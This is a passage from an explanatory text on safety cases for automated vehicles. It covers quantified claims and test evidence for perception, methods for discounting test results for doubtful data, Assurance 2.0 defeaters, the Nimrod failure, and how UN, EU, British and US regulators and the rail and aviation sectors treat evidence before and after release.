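The argument is that a collision can happen in only three ways, with a separate claim for each. Perception may fail to report the obstacle properly, the car may fail to stop after a proper report, or it may keep driving in rain or fog that the monitor failed to detect.

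| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In dry, clear weather, perception fails to report fewer than one obstacle in 2,000 from 50 metres away, with a distance accurate to 2 metres | A test: 7,400 staged approaches without a failure |
| After a report that accurate, the car always stops in time | A proof based on the braking contract, with track tests of the braking rate |
| The monitor overlooks less than 1% of rain and fog | A test of the monitor: 370 staged showers and fog banks, all detected |

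If weather records show that the car would meet 5% of its obstacles in rain or fog, and it hits every obstacle it meets in weather the monitor has overlooked, the collision rate is below

0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Each test supports its limit with 97.5% confidence, so the developer can claim the result with 95% confidence. The proof adds nothing to the failure rate as long as its assumptions hold.

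An assessor can now see which parts of the argument to challenge. The staged obstacles may be easier to detect than real ones, and water from a sprinkler may not look like rain to the monitor. The three claims also leave out the two seconds in which the car is still slowing down after the monitor has detected rain. The car could hit a crate in that time even if all three claims were true. The developer needs to add a fourth claim covering those two seconds or set a lower speed limit.

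### Adjusting a test result for doubts about the data

The reliability of a test result depends on the quality of the test data. In an example from Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, a perception system passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, so its recall, the share of real objects that it detects, is 99.5%, above the target of 98%. They reduce this estimate to 98.76% to allow for wrong labels and for test data that may not represent conditions on the road. The reduced estimate is still above the target, but its lower bound is below it.

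The method is in Herd and Burton (2024), *Can you trust your ML metrics?* It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* passes and *s* failures, they are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The three add up to 1. For the 40,000 tests, belief is 0.99495, disbelief is 0.005 and uncertainty is only 0.00005.

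The analyst then discounts the opinion by how far the data deserve trust. Belief and disbelief are both multiplied by the trust, and whatever they lose becomes uncertainty. Trust of 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the representativeness of the data reproduces the published figure. Together they come to about 0.985, which leaves belief at 0.9801 and raises uncertainty to 0.0150. The estimate counts half of the uncertainty as passes:

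0.9801 + 0.0150/2 = 0.9876

The adjustment affects the lower bound much more. The method treats 40,000 tests on slightly doubtful data much like 131 tests on perfect data, because a test with only 131 cases would leave the same uncertainty of 0.015. With these figures, the lower end of the 95% interval drops from 99.4% to about 96.3%. Even a perfect score on a million tests would raise it only to about 97%, still short of the target. The developer would do better to spend the money on checking labels and collecting more representative data.

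The result depends heavily on the trust figures. A developer can measure label quality by having people relabel a sample, but there is no comparable way to measure representativeness, so the figure of 0.99 is largely a judgement. Counting half of the uncertainty as passes is also a convention. The method treats bad data only as a source of uncertainty, whether the data makes the system look better or worse than it is. In the earlier example of storms that bring down branches, unrepresentative tests made perception look about eight times better than it was.

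Herd and Burton's experiment shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions. They trained a network on German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of 480 construction-site signs, or 98%. Accounting for sample size alone, they put the lower bound on this rate at 95.6%. Allowing for errors in the network's stated confidence reduced the bound to 94%. When they also assumed that the test data covered only 90% of the relevant combinations of conditions, it fell to 70%. They say further work must establish how well these ranges match the real statistical uncertainty.

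*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds an allowance for faulty data to the measured failure rate. In its example, an allowance of 0.1% reduces the number of misses allowed in a test from 149 to 64. For the 40,000 tests, adding 0.5% for labels and 1% for unrepresentative data gives a failure rate of 2%, which is exactly the limit and leaves no margin for chance. This method is easier to explain to an assessor, but somebody still has to justify the allowances.

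Neither method can make up for a test that left out the dangerous cases. They are useful mainly because they require a developer to quantify a doubt that would otherwise only be described in an appendix.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

In Assurance 2.0, the method behind the safety case for Wayve's end-to-end system, engineers have to record and address such doubts, which are called defeaters. Doubt about the two seconds after the rain starts would be an example.

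Chen and colleagues list five kinds of step that an Assurance 2.0 argument may contain. For the braking car, engineers would first make "the car is safe" concrete as a limit of one collision per 1,000 obstacles. They would then decompose that claim into three and calculate the combined rate. A fourth kind of step brings in evidence, such as a test log. The fifth and riskiest is substitution, in which one claim stands in for another, as when engineers use results from staged obstacles to support a claim about real ones. Each step can have a side claim that justifies it. For this substitution, the side claim is that the staged obstacles are at least as hard to detect as the real ones. Side claims let an assessor who disagrees with a step identify exactly which statement to challenge.

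The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet for a car on an open road, where new information arrives every week.

Herd and Burton describe an earlier method that scores a claim three out of five if engineers have eliminated three of its five defeaters. They warn that this score doesn't mean 60% confidence. One of the two remaining defeaters might be fatal to the claim, and the team may not have thought of a sixth.

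Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) organises the company's case around the absence of unreasonable risk. It sorts hazards into three layers: system architecture, the car's behaviour, and operations in service. When a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, the error belonged to the third layer, which a case about software alone would leave out. Waymo has to show that its cars meet its safety criteria, and also justify those criteria and the methods used to evaluate them. The document explains how Waymo builds its case, but outsiders can't use it to check the evidence behind a particular release.

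It is hard to say whether safety cases catch errors. Much of what engineers know about this comes from accident investigations, which are a biased sample because they exclude the accidents that good safety cases prevented.

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had been the best chance to discover the design flaws behind the fire, but it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

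Critics of safety cases fear that somebody who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and will find some. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. They also list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has yet to solve. Defeaters help only if somebody wants to find them, and the engineers who built the car may be the wrong people to ask. Herd and Burton cite a method in which assessors score both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is.

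I think the criticism is right about the risk but isn't a reason to abandon safety cases, because a developer without one can be just as biased and leaves outsiders with no written argument to check. It is a strong reason to have someone independent challenge the case before release.

### What the authorities ask for

Regulators differ in how much they examine before a car is released and how much they leave until afterwards. The table shows the position in December 2026.

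| | Tests before release | Audit before release | Data from operation | Evidence about one element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Simulation, track and road tests, plus tests the assessor chooses | The main check, covering the company's safety management and its safety case | Required | Can support the case, which has to cover the whole driving task |
| European Union | Performance requirements and tests set by regulation | Documents from the manufacturer on the remaining risk | Required | Many ordinary components can have their own approval, but the driving system is assessed as a unit |
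| Great Britain | The Act fixes no particular mix | The government must authorise the vehicle | The government must monitor performance | Authorisation covers vehicles |
| United States (federal) | No approval test for the driving system | None | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Some equipment, such as tyres, has its own standard, but perception and planning don't |

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries that don't, such as the United States and Canada. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria.

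GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global text as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, and a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task. A supplier's tests of a perception system could therefore go into the case, but couldn't replace evidence about the complete system. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict criteria for credibility. Bloomfield and colleagues had good reason to want such criteria, because their golf-cart trials exposed so many problems with the test equipment that they were unsure whether to trust even the results they had expected.

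Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal of April 2026, published by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose scenarios based on the system's design, its operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. A sensible assessor would turn on the sprinklers while the braking car was driving at full speed. The assessor may also run the tests in a simulator, within the simulator's capabilities.

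This arrangement suits a machine for which nobody can write a complete list of tests, and it means developers can't train the car to pass a fixed list. But it depends on assessors who can find gaps that the company's own engineers missed, and a few confirmatory tests provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also may not rely on learning that changes the system while it drives, so the version on the road is the one the assessor examined, at least until the next update. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human-driver standard as long as they explain their choice. One manufacturer might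 model a reference driver with a fixed reaction time and check that the car stops for an obstacle whenever that driver would. Another might start from how careful people behave, such as by slowing down before a bend they can't see around. The two methods could produce different verdicts on the same car.

Neither text is binding everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted under the treaty unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to act on the global text through its own rulemaking.

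The European Union approves vehicles before they are sold. Its approval scheme covers whole vehicles, systems, components and separate technical units, and incorporates UN regulations (European Commission, 2025). A lamp maker can therefore get a lamp approved and sell it to several car makers.

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles treats perception, planning and control together as one driving system. It sets performance requirements and tests, but according to its preamble, the systems are so complex that manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk.

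European law on factory machines comes closer to accepting evidence about a single learned element. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess a safety component that uses machine learning, such as a camera that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes, in which the notified body examines a sample of the product, examines each unit, or assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. Under the AI Act, it can also ask for the training data and for access to the model.

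This is easier to manage in a factory than on a road, because the owner controls the lighting, the layout and who may enter. But Locherer and colleagues say that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic way to assess such components, and that there may be too few qualified bodies.

They also suggest continuing to check claims after approval with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds and raise an alarm when it doesn't. For a person detector, the indicator might count the successive camera frames in which the detector misses a person, with more than five in a row counting as a violation. To identify a miss, the system needs other evidence that a person was there, such as a second sensor or a later review of the recording.

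Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may drive itself, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details of the evidence to those principles and to later regulations. It gives unusual weight to what happens after authorisation, as the government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and inspectors can investigate incidents.

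Britain has also proposed, with the European Commission, allowing virtual tests under other UN vehicle rules, using Regulation 185 as the model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the proposal succeeds, the criteria for a credible simulator will matter beyond automated driving.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in later if it finds a defect. Some states, including California, also require permits. The federal standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so a car could meet all of them and still fail to stop for a school bus. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of 81 of these standards to find out how they apply to unusual vehicles, including automated ones.

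Data from operation are therefore the main evidence. NHTSA (2026) asked for permission to keep collecting incident reports for another three years, with lighter requirements. Both Waymo's comparison with human drivers and the IIHS analysis rely on these reports, so any detail that NHTSA drops could weaken the next comparison.

NHTSA (2026) also invited comments on the draft UN rules and how they might affect future American rules. The agency doesn't appear close to changing its approach. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that it spent the first half of the year pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers, and asked in January which existing standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

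The American approach has produced the best public evidence about driverless cars so far, because the cars are on the road and companies must report their crashes. But it can't show whether a new company's first cars are safe. The UN approach at least requires someone outside the company to read the safety argument before the cars go on the road.

### Reusing approved elements on railways and in aircraft

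Railways have reused approved elements for decades. EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of signalling electronics, allows one safety case for a generic product, another for a generic application of it, and a third for a particular installation.

An axle counter counts the wheels entering and leaving a section of track so that the signalling system can detect when the section is empty. The manufacturer writes the product's safety case once, including application conditions such as the permitted temperatures, train speeds and wheel sizes. A railway that buys the counter doesn't repeat the manufacturer's tests, but it has to show that its own line meets the conditions and that the complete signalling system is safe.

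The application conditions serve the same purpose as the assumption in a contract. They work because the list is short and people can check it. An axle counter has one task, and its output is a simple count or a clear-or-occupied signal. If it detects its own failure, it can report the section as occupied and stop the trains.

The US Federal Aviation Administration can authorise a piece of equipment, such as an altimeter, against a published minimum standard, but the aircraft maker still needs approval to install it. In 2004 the agency also set out how a software developer could get credit for a reusable component, provided the developer tells later users which evidence they can reuse and what they still have to do. Standard tests for vibration, temperature and electrical interference help because equipment makers know roughly what conditions their product will face.

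Aviation engineers start with how often an aircraft function may fail and divide that allowance among its parts, but current guidance doesn't explain how to turn a part's share into a performance requirement for a machine-learning component. If a function may fail once in 10 million flight hours, a network that checks ten images a second for the runway would process 360 billion images in that time. Requiring at most one wrong answer among them would be far too strict if the aircraft can ignore a single error, and it wouldn't distinguish isolated errors from long runs of them.

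The car industry has a scheme similar to the railway one. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", using assumed requirements because the supplier doesn't know which car the element will go into. The car maker must check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. This works reasonably well for a brake controller, whose supplier can list the voltages, temperatures and commands it must handle. It is harder for a perception network, because the supplier would have to list everything about a road that affects what the network detects, including conditions nobody has noticed yet.
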